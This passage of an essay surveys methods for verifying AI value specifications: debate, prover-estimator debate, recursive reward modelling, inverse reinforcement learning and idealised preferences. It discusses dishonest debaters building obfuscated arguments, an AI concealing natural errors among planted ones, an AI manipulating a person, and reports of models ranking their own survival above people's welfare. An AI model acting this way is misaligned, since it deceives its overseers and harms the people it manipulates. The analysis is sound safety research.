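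For more complicated rules with $d$ separate cut-offs, learning takes about $d$ examples but checking takes only about $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$, that is roughly 10,000 examples for learning and 100 for checking, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is looser here, because the error can be up to twice the best possible, plus $\varepsilon$. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe another family of models for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, whatever the company knows.

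In another of their protocols, the client needs answers that only the company can supply. The client mixes in questions whose answers it already has, and the company can't tell which ones they are. If the company lied on 5% of questions, 100 of these known questions would expose it 99.4% of the time. A tester could likewise mix in value questions that people have already answered.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends the approach with protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions, though these functions are much simpler than a large neural network. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) connects this kind of verification with testing whether data follow a given distribution.

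For a value object, the client's examples would be human judgements. If they came from the careless rater who always picks the longer answer, the client would approve a model that does the same. The guarantee also covers only the average error on ordinary cases, so a value object could pass the check and still overrate the rare outcomes that a powerful search would find.

### Choosing between two value objects

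Two competing provers can direct the judge to rare cases. Suppose two teams have each built a value object that classifies every outcome as acceptable or unacceptable, and the objects differ on one outcome in a billion. A random test would need about a billion outcomes to find one difference.

The protocol of Canetti and colleagues starts by counting the disagreements. This is the table problem again, with an entry of 1 where the objects disagree and 0 where they agree. The judge then picks a number at random, say 412, and asks the systems for the 412th disagreement in a fixed order. The judge uses the same counting method to check that exactly 411 disagreements come before it. Repeating this gives the judge a fair sample of disagreements, and neither system can choose cases that favour one object.

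Each system then says which verdict is correct for each sampled outcome. If their answers differ, the judge decides one disputed case and trusts the system that was right about it on all the others, so the judge answers at most one question about values. If one object is wrong in 60% of the disagreements between the objects, a sample of 100 will identify it as the worse object about 98% of the time.

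However, the provers may have to search every possible outcome to find where the two models disagree. Canetti and colleagues show that no protocol with this guarantee can avoid such a search in general, even if the provers can read both models' parameters, because a protocol that avoided it could be used to solve the satisfiability problem. They give an efficient version for functions that depend on only a few known inputs. The protocol compares only the two models it receives, so the one it picks may still be bad.

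### Debate

Most arguments about whether an outcome is good are not tables of numbers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more general method, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a person judges which one gave the most true, useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them debate each other and rewarding the winner.

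*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that uses a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can quickly check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

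In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can decide. A judge alone can confirm an answer that comes with a short proof, and questions of this kind form a class called NP. Debate can also settle questions of the form "Is there a plan such that for every objection there is a reply?", even when the objections and replies continue for many rounds. Irving and colleagues argue that it reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. This result assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement, which could take unlimited computing power.

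"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels it saw, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Competition can therefore help a judge that has very little information, but the experiment used a task whose right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

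Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, these experiments show "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. Researchers check the judge against the datasets' known answers, so the results are weaker evidence about questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

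Experiments also revealed a serious problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts so difficult that the honest debater can't tell which part is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that these arguments emerged naturally in the experiments, and suggest that debates in some settings are likely to end in them.

Prime numbers give an example. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime, even when no computer could find its factors. Suppose a number is the product of two primes of several hundred digits each. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run the fast test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which one to challenge.

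With a small number such as 8,633, the honest debater could try every possible factor and find that $8{,}633 = 89 \times 97$. In the table example, the honest system knew the entries, so it could always point to the half that was wrong. Here the honest debater has to guess. If each claim splits into ten and only one of the ten is false, a guess is right one time in ten. Six correct guesses in a row happen once in a million debates, so training would hardly ever reward the honest side.

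The same thing could happen with values. A system could defend a harmful policy by splitting the claim that it is good for people into hundreds of forecasts about its effects. People might be confident that at least one forecast was wrong without being able to tell which.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by not splitting claims into smaller and smaller parts. It proves that the side arguing for the correct answer always gets the larger expected reward, even with limited computing time, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. In the programming example, they would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works.

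### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the splitting but change what the opponent has to do. One system, the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low. It receives a reward proportional to the error if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The process repeats with the chosen subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

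In the prime number example, suppose the estimator thinks that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor but doesn't know which. It gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. The prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If a judge could check that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

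The prover can't profit from a flaw that neither side can locate, and the estimator never has to locate it.

This rule also makes it harder to defend some true claims, since the estimator can express a little doubt about every part. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. An argument is *ρ-stable* if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If there are 600 studies, 400 support the drug, and at least 100 of those would have to be overturned to remove the majority. A 25% doubt about each of the 400 could be enough, if it means that a random 100 of them are wrong. So $\rho$ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study changes the conclusion with a probability of at most 4%. A ten-step proof is less stable because one wrong step can ruin it. Its $\rho$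 is 10, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can always earn an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ rounds of splitting, provided that the argument is ρ-stable and the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up. Second, for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward low. This second part requires neither stability nor answerable subclaims. A prover that can't find a stable argument for a true claim loses, so the method errs towards rejecting true claims.

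For stable arguments, the honest side can get a useful training signal from far fewer debates than it would need by guessing. With ten subclaims at each step, six rounds and $\rho = 4$, it would need on the order of $4^6 = 4{,}096$ debates, while guessing would take a million. Developers could also tell from the prover's average reward whether the training had worked.

The theorem has practical limits. Its bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one can't be run because each step needs the true answers, so real training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The July 2026 version of the paper describes using these ideas to train language models as the central open empirical question. The results also concern averages,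 so they do not guarantee that the judge will be right in every debate.

### Assistants that help to train their successors

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive reward modelling*, a way to help the judge without a debate. People first train a system on tasks they can evaluate unaided. They then use this system to help them evaluate a more capable one, which in turn helps them evaluate the next.

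For example, training a system to write novels would be slow and expensive if someone had to read every novel. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people could train the assistants in the usual way. The proposal depends on results being generally easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of some tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions, where an evaluator may need an explanation as well as the answer.

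Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one assistant to the next. Suppose the first assistant misleads people in 1% of evaluations. If each new system doubles the previous error rate, the seventh will mislead people in 64% of evaluations. If each system instead corrects half of its predecessor's errors and adds 1% of its own, the rate will never exceed 2%. They suggest using groups of assistants, or training assistants to look for mistakes, to keep errors from growing.

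The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody evaluates some aspect of the result, the next system may optimise it in an undesirable direction. OpenAI's goblins are a mild example, because no standard test checked for them. Leike and colleagues propose having one system divide up the evaluation and another look for what the first left out. The second system could find a forgotten aspect of a value specification, but people would still have to decide whether it mattered.

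### When the last step is a value judgement

Suppose two systems debate whether the café plan from the first section is sound. They may narrow the dispute to the rent and settle it by showing the judge the lease. But suppose they agree on every figure. The café has a 30% chance of succeeding, failure would cost the man his savings, and he has wanted to run a café for 20 years. One system argues that he should go ahead and the other that he shouldn't. The judge can't look up the answer and has to decide whether the chance of success is worth risking his savings.

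In the theorems about debate, the human judgement in the last step is correct by definition. The theorems therefore show how to extend a person's judgement to larger questions, but not that the judgement is right. If judges prefer answers that praise the user, debate can reproduce that preference accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the open problems.

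Splitting a question about values also requires a rule for combining the answers. The total of a table is, by definition, the sum of the totals of its halves. Values often don't add up like this, and people disagree about how to combine, for example, one person's liberty and another's safety. Any rule for doing so is part of the theory behind the specification. If the rule is wrong, a judge who answers every small question correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion.

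Some of the most important claims are also unstable. "This value object leads to no disaster in any of 1,000 areas of life" is false if there is a single exception, so its $\rho$ is 1,000. Even if the claim were true, an estimator could cast complete doubt on it by giving each area a 0.1% chance of disaster. The designers could set the rewards to allow for such a high $\rho$, but then an honest prover's guaranteed reward would be tiny.

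For coherent extrapolated volition, how much assistants can help depends on how far the result is from people's present views. Yudkowsky distinguished three distances. At a short distance, a person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it became obvious. At a long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. Assistants can supply explanations, and perhaps the education, but no protocol that ends with a person's judgement can settle a question that the person can't understand.

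### Who checks the checker?

If a system helps check a value object, someone has to check that system, and any system used for that check needs checking too. Yudkowsky's rule for ending this regress was that programmers should verify that an AI is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly before they set it irrevocably in motion. He also warned that trusting each part of a system is not a reason to trust the whole. He thought, though he wasn't sure, that a finished theory would show what verification was sufficient and whether it should include a Last Judge.

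Recursive reward modelling is fully subject to this regress because each system depends on the one before it. The table method mostly avoids it, because the judge only has to trust that one of the two systems is honest, without knowing which, and then personally checks the last entry. An AI that writes formal proofs requires even less trust, since a small program can check each proof.

The rules for the checking can be wrong too. An earlier version of the paper on prover–estimator debate defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its current authors found and fixed the mistake. If developers had relied on the original theorem, they would have been trusting an invalid proof, however carefully they ran the debates.

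Programmers could try to apply Yudkowsky's rule by planting errors in a value object and seeing whether the AI finds more of them than colleagues who don't know where they are, though natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. When the AI reports an error that nobody planted, the programmers can ask for an example and judge it themselves. They can't check a report that no errors remain this way, so they have to rely on the AI's record of finding errors.

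The record is also less informative if the AI can recognise planted errors, because it could report all of those and leave out a natural one. The programmers could reward a competing system for every error that the AI missed or concealed. They would then need only one of the two systems to report an error, but they would still have to recognise it as an error.

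## How could anyone know that the extracted preferences are the right ones?

Even if the code for extracting people's values has no bugs and the data are accurate and unlimited, the result can still be wrong, because very different values can produce exactly the same data. Values are *identifiable* if enough evidence would single them out, and evidence of people's behavior alone is usually not sufficient to do this.

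*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers what someone wants from their behaviour by looking for a reward function that explains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is the best one. One of them gives every outcome a reward of zero, so no action is better than any other and whatever the person does is optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect, and Martin calls this a degenerate solution in his lecture slides. A system that adopted it would explain everyone's behaviour perfectly but have no reason to help anyone.

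Early IRL programs excluded constant rewards by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But this method assumes that people act well by their own standards. Under that assumption, a man who keeps lending money to a cousin who never repays him would seem to want to lose the money. To avoid such conclusions, a program has to allow for mistakes and have some way to tell them from unusual preferences.

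### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns wants into actions, and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a person's behaviour $\pi$ if

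$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Maria has coffee instead of tea in the morning, a burger instead of a salad at lunch, and an evening on the sofa instead of at the gym. Here are three compatible explanations:

| Maria's choice | Rational, with reward $R$ | Anti-rational, with reward $-R$ | Fixed habits, with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, not tea | Coffee 1, tea 0; she picks the higher | Coffee −1, tea 0; she picks the lower | Both 0; she always has coffee |
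| Burger, not salad | Burger 1, salad 0; she picks the higher | Burger −1, salad 0; she picks the lower | Both 0; she always has a burger |
| Sofa, not gym | Sofa 1, gym 0; she picks the higher | Sofa −1, gym 0; she picks the lower | Both 0; she always sits on the sofa |

An AI that accepted the first explanation would bring Maria more burgers. One that accepted the second would bring her salads and send her to the gym, and one that accepted the third would do nothing. Watching Maria for longer wouldn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover every situation she might face. The problem remains even if the AI can already predict everything she would do, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

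Any reward function is compatible with Maria's behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and does what Maria does. The AI therefore can't rule out that it is making a very bad mistake. Suppose it must choose between two options, one worth 1 to her and the other worth −1, without knowing which is which. Picking one may lose her 2 points, while tossing a coin loses her 1 point on average, which is half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can do better than this in general, because for every policy some reward function makes the regret at least half of the maximum.

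Most people who know Maria would prefer a fourth explanation, that she likes coffee and wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation when she is tired. This also fits all three choices, and an AI that accepted it would let her have the coffee and help her get to the gym.

### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A bias towards simplicity doesn't favour sensible explanations when the task is to extract preferences, although it usually does in similar machine learning problems.

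Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Maria's behaviour is a million bits long. No compatible explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces her behaviour. The three explanations in the table are hardly any longer than that program. The first, for example, adds only two instructions to it, "give 1 point to whatever Maria would do, and 0 to everything else" and "pick the option with the most points".

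The fourth explanation also has to describe how strong each temptation is, when Maria gives in, and how much worse off this makes her. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if these details take another 1,000 bits, the rule makes the fourth explanation $2^{1000}$ times less likely than the first. Since both explanations predict the same behaviour, no observation can change this ratio.

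Simplicity doesn't determine the sign of the reward function either. If we multiply the fourth explanation's reward function by −1 and reverse its planner so that it treats each reward as its opposite, the two changes cancel out and Maria's behaviour stays the same. The new explanation implies that she hates being healthy, but it is only a few bits longer than the original.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so in a language designed for the purpose, a single symbol could stand for the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the designer of such a language would already need to know the answer. They also show that taking a program's running time into account doesn't remove the problem. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation has to be longer. One of their supporting examples is an experiment in which the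 last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account of someone's biases would have to include such details.

### What else could count as evidence

People regularly work out what others want, and often agree, so the problem seems to have a solution. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this only because they share *normative assumptions*, which they did not learn from observing behaviour. One could be that if someone regrets a choice soon afterwards, it was probably a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend building a few such assumptions into the extraction procedure and letting it infer the rest from data.

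The extracted values would depend on which assumptions the programmers chose, and people don't always agree on those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

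If we ask Maria what she wants, her answer is more behaviour to interpret. An anti-rational Maria would give the same answer as a rational Maria with the opposite preferences. To take her at her word, we have to assume that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell us. That assumption is reasonable when the question is what she wants for lunch, but less reasonable for the man in the first section who preferred the answer that praised his café plan.

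Looking inside the person can help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and trust that his confident betting means he has the cards. For this hand, these two motives correspond to exactly opposite reward functions.

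If Alice were a computer program, her code could show what she prefers. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it is above 50%. Another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it is below 50%. An inspector could easily tell the two apart, provided the variable called "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that. In a brain, nobody has labelled the variables. The same difficulty would arise with June Ku's code, described in the section on proof.

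An AI can also change the behaviour it is learning from. Suppose it is 99% sure that Maria's present wants are her real ones. It gives a 1% chance to the theory that her real wants are whatever she pursues, even after someone has manipulated her. If the AI leaves her alone, the result is worth 10 by either theory. It could instead talk her into an obsession with collecting bottle tops, which are easy to supply. That is worth 9.5 by her present wants, since it takes up some of her time, and 100 by the other theory. The expected value is

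$$0.99 \times 9.5 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 10.4$$

so the AI would manipulate her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general form of this calculation. It shows that even a small probability on the wrong theory of what counts as wanting can determine what a system does.

### What even a rational person's choices leave open

Even if we know exactly how a person's choices depend on their values, the values can still be ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how ambiguous they are for several kinds of evidence, assuming an infinite amount of it. The reward function is *partially identifiable* if the evidence narrows down the possibilities but leaves more than one.

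Partial identifiability is often harmless. If the evidence can't distinguish between a reward function and twice that function, it doesn't matter which one a system learns, because both favour the same actions. Let $f(R)$ be the evidence that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever we want to compute from it, such as the best plan. The evidence is sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

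for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. In words, any two reward functions that the evidence can't distinguish must lead to the same plan.

Comparisons from a person who makes random mistakes can be better evidence of preferences than comparisons from someone who never errs. If someone who never errs picks A over B, we learn only that they prefer A. If a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and they pick A 73% of the time, we also learn that A is worth one point more to them. The size of the difference matters when a system has to choose between gambles.

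This works only if the person's mistakes follow the formula. Suppose the mistakes come from inattention, and the person picks the worse option 10% of the time whatever the stakes. They would choose coffee over tea 90% of the time, and saving a life over losing one 90% of the time. The formula would put both differences at $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points, and a system that used these scores would accept a slightly higher risk to someone's life to get the person coffee instead of tea.

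A change of circumstances can also make harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose Maria can take a bus, which is on time half the time, or walk, which is worth 4 points to her. Arriving on time by bus is worth 10 points and arriving late is worth 0, so the bus is worth 5 on average and she takes it. A reward function that gives 10 points for arriving late and 0 for arriving on time also makes the bus worth 5. If the two functions are otherwise identical, nothing Maria does on this timetable can distinguish them.

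Then the bus company improves its service, and 90% of buses are on time. The bus is now worth 9 points to Maria but only 1 under the other reward function, so a system that had learned that function would tell her to walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the new environment differs from the old one in enough situations, evidence from the old one puts essentially no limit on what the learned reward function favours in the new one.

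This result assumes that the value of an action can depend in any way on what happens next. If we instead know that being late is equally bad whether Maria comes by bus or by taxi, we can learn something about buses from her choices about taxis. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of evidence with different ambiguities leaves less room for error than using either alone. But they note that most kinds of evidence have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest observing people in several environments. That would help in the bus example but not with the explanations in the table above, which agree in every environment.

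Circumstances could change greatly when a value object guides a powerful system. People have so far made their choices in a world where nobody could redesign a climate or live for 500 years, and the system might be able to offer both.

### Small mistakes about how people choose

Nobody knows exactly how choices depend on values, so an IRL program has to rely on an assumed *behavioural model*, usually that people choose the best option or that they choose better options more often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that building a complete model would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore ask how wrong the inferred values can be when the model is only slightly wrong.

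Some mistakes are harmless. If a program overestimates how random people's choices are, it infers rewards that are too large but in the right proportions, so it still ranks every plan correctly.

A mistake about how much people discount the future can be much worse. The section on test questions described a reward function that adds points when a robot enters the kitchen and takes them away when it leaves, without affecting which behaviour is best. For a person who discounts the future, the numbers have to allow for the delay. Suppose that entering the kitchen is worth 990 points, each further step spent there costs 10, and leaving costs 1,000. A person who multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay gains nothing by going in and staying:

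$$990 - 10\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 990 - 990 = 0$$

They also gain nothing by going in and straight out again. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 therefore treats these kitchen points as irrelevant, and it may learn a reward function that includes them. If the true factor is 0.98, the steps in the kitchen lose only 490 points in total, while going in to stay is worth 500. A system that used the learned reward with the true factor would go into the kitchen and stay there, although nobody wants it to.

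If the discount factors were closer together, larger kitchen points would have the same effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead a program to a reward function whose STARC distance from the true one is about 0.5, meaning that the two functions rank plans in almost unrelated ways. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so small errors are practically certain.

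They prove the same for errors about how the world responds to actions, and the bus example shows why. With a reward of 1,005 for arriving on time and −995 for arriving late, the bus is worth 5 points if 50% of buses are on time, slightly more than a walk worth 4. Raising the on-time share to 51% makes the bus worth 25, much more than anything worth 20.

Even an almost exact picture of what people choose can fail to show what they prefer. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 0.001 points and another prefers B to A by the same amount. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first picks A 50.025% of the time and the second picks it 49.975% of the time. Even with about 16 million choices from each, a statistician would be only fairly confident about who prefers what. If both people really are nearly indifferent, this example is less alarming than the others, because neither loses much from a mistake.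 A mistake would matter if they cared a great deal but chose almost at random, perhaps because the options were hard to understand.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a program is unlikely to learn rewards as strange as the kitchen points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a program fails their test if there is a single bad case, even if it would do well for most reward functions. Programmers can exclude strange cases by allowing only certain rewards, such as simple ones, but then they have to be sure that the allowed rewards include the true values.

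Experimental results are somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tried many models of human bias from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Other researchers have added particular biases to the model, such as the tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead of writing it by hand, but met significant practical difficulties.

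So better psychology should improve the extracted values, though no one can yet say how good it would have to be to guarantee low regret. A held-back test set wouldn't answer this, because it tests whether the model and the reward function together predict people's choices, and all the explanations of Maria's behaviour pass that test.

### Values fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers have extracted a value object from choices on a large scale, but the choices came from language models instead of people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only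 "A" or "B" as an answer.

A model may answer differently when the same two outcomes appear in the other order, so the researchers asked in both orders, several times, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, and adjusted these numbers to fit the choices. Let $d$ be the average utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their two variances. The predicted chance that the model chooses $x$ is

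$$P = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. If the average utilities differ by 1, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time when each variance is 0.5 and 69% of the time when each variance is 2. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs that were likely to be most informative.

The larger models were more decisive, and a single set of utilities fitted their choices better. For the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with about 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and are not just repeating opinions from their training data. They report that some of the values are disturbing, and that in some cases a model valued itself above people.

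The choices have a structure that random answers would lack. It is harder to say whether the fitted utilities are the model's values, because the method assumes that each answer reflects what the model prefers, apart from noise. A model that always gave the answer it expected from a helpful assistant, or from a robot in a science-fiction story, would also answer coherently as long as it kept to one character. The utilities would then describe that character, and a different question might bring out another one.

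The two-answer format can also hide the difference between having no view about two outcomes and judging them equally good. If a model has no view and always answers "A", it chooses each outcome half the time across both orders, so the formula gives them equal utility. A model that carefully compared the outcomes and found them equally good would get the same result. A third option, such as "neither" or "I don't know", could separate these cases. It might also show that some apparently firm preferences exist only because the model had to choose.

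The utilities can still be useful despite these doubts. If a model consistently ranks its own survival above people's welfare, developers should want to know why, whatever the answers represent. The next step would be to check whether the model also acts on that ranking when it is doing real tasks instead of answering a questionnaire.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's utilities to match the views of a citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data. An inspector can check such a change because the assembly's views are a separate standard to compare it with. But those views could also be mistaken, and judging whether they are requires a standard other than what people currently prefer.

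### What would make preferences "right"?

Many philosophers have proposed that what is good for a person is what they would want under better conditions, for example if they were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. These theories explain how Fred can be mistaken in wanting box A. They also give an extraction procedure a definite target, if the conditions determine a single answer.

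The philosopher David Sobel challenged the idea that a fully informed version of a person could judge which life is best for them in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives, this judge would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing others. Someone who has spent 20 years in a big city can't experience village life the way a person who has never left the village does. Trying the lives one after another doesn't solve this, because each one changes how the next feels, and the verdict may depend on the order. Erasing the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end might avoid this, but it is not clear that anyone could combine those memories into a single judgement, or that this judge would still share enough with the original person to speak for them.

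David Enoch (2005), in *Why Idealize?*, asks why better conditions should matter. We consult a working clock instead of a broken one because it is a better guide to the time, which doesn't depend on clocks. If values were also independent of what people want, we could consult well-informed people for the same reason. But the theories in question hold that things are valuable *because* people would want them, so there is no independent value for well-informed people to judge more accurately, and the choice of conditions looks arbitrary.

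A defender can answer that information has a special role, because learning where the diamond is helps Fred get what he already cares about, and no independent standard of value is needed for that. This is a good answer for the "knew more" part of Yudkowsky's proposal, but it is weaker for the part about being more like the people we wish we were, because that changes what Fred cares about.

Yudkowsky gives a case of this second kind. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is an excuse. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of his hatred one day. If the extrapolation reduces Fred's hatred, he is horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the plan as part of Fred's volition.

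Almost everyone will agree with this result, but one could also make Fred consistent by removing his belief about hatred and keeping the hatred, and the resulting Fred would have no regrets. Yudkowsky removes the hatred instead because Fred wants to stop hating and because this wish would grow stronger over the years. He adds that, in general, the extrapolation should count only desires the person would want counted. The extrapolation therefore follows Fred's standards, not the programmer's, but someone must first decide which of Fred's thoughts are standards and which are impulses.

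### More than one endpoint

The rule that people should decide how to extrapolate themselves can have several consistent results. Suppose Fred is torn between loyalty to his village and a life of travel. Loyalty has a weight of 51% in his decisions, and travel has 49%. Whenever he reflects, he decides to become a little more like the person he mostly wants to be, which doubles the distance from an even split. The weight on loyalty goes

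$$51,\; 52,\; 54,\; 58,\; 66,\; 82,\; 100$$

and then stays there. If it had started at 49%, it would have fallen to zero in the same number of steps. The loyal Fred and the travelling Fred both approve of their own values and of the way they reached them. A two-point difference at the start, which could come from a bad night's sleep or a small error in reading his brain, decides between them.

Joe Carlsmith (2021) develops this worry in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. There are many ways to idealise a person, and the idealised versions may disagree about what matters and which of them to trust. Choosing the best process takes the kind of value judgement that the idealisation was meant to supply. Carlsmith still thinks it can be useful to ask what a wiser version of oneself would say, but he doubts that there is always a fact to discover, and suggests that at some point people may simply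 have to decide what to value.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolations to diverge. He wrote that versions of Fred with slightly different histories would probably write different AIs. He treats this divergence as *spread* and proposes that the system act less where there is more of it. If the loyal Fred and the travelling Fred disagree, the system should leave both lives open to the real Fred and wait for him to choose. Where all the versions agree, for instance that nobody should destroy the village, it can act.

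He also wanted a "no" to count for more than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but it would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. With this precaution, a value object would only have to avoid outcomes that a substantial share of the acceptable extrapolations would regret, so it would not have to be uniquely right.

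Verifiers could measure this by running the extrapolation many times, varying the order in which Fred hears the arguments, the errors in the brain reading and the definition of "knew more", and recording which conclusions survive. A single run would not be enough, because the run that ends with the loyal Fred contains no sign that another outcome was possible. If 95% of the variations agree about a conclusion, it is at least not an accident of one programmer's choices.

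The figure depends on which variations they include. If Fred spends his time with people who encourage his hatred of Steve in half of the runs, more runs will end with him approving of killing Steve. Yudkowsky allows that the extrapolation might exclude some social influences as not worth following, and most people would leave out the runs with this one because they already think that hatred makes people worse.

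## Can a final human review or later correction catch what the checks miss?

Someone who distrusts an extrapolation could wait until it has finished and look at the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to do this. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

The judge could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky's rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Programmers who could adjust the result would be choosing the future for everybody else, while programmers who refuse to launch leave humanity no worse off than before. (This assumes that nobody else is about to launch something worse.)

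People can steer the outcome with an off switch if they use it often enough. A programmer who wants the future to follow his own religion could keep rejecting results, changing the code slightly each time, until one suited him. Choosing one of $n$ results gives him $\log_2 n$ bits of influence: 1.6 bits for three results, 4 bits for 16 and about 10 bits for 1,000. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of three tries. After a failure, the team might extrapolate from an idealised generic human instead of from humanity as it is. But he thought a team whose first try failed should rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

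### The ancient Greeks' problem

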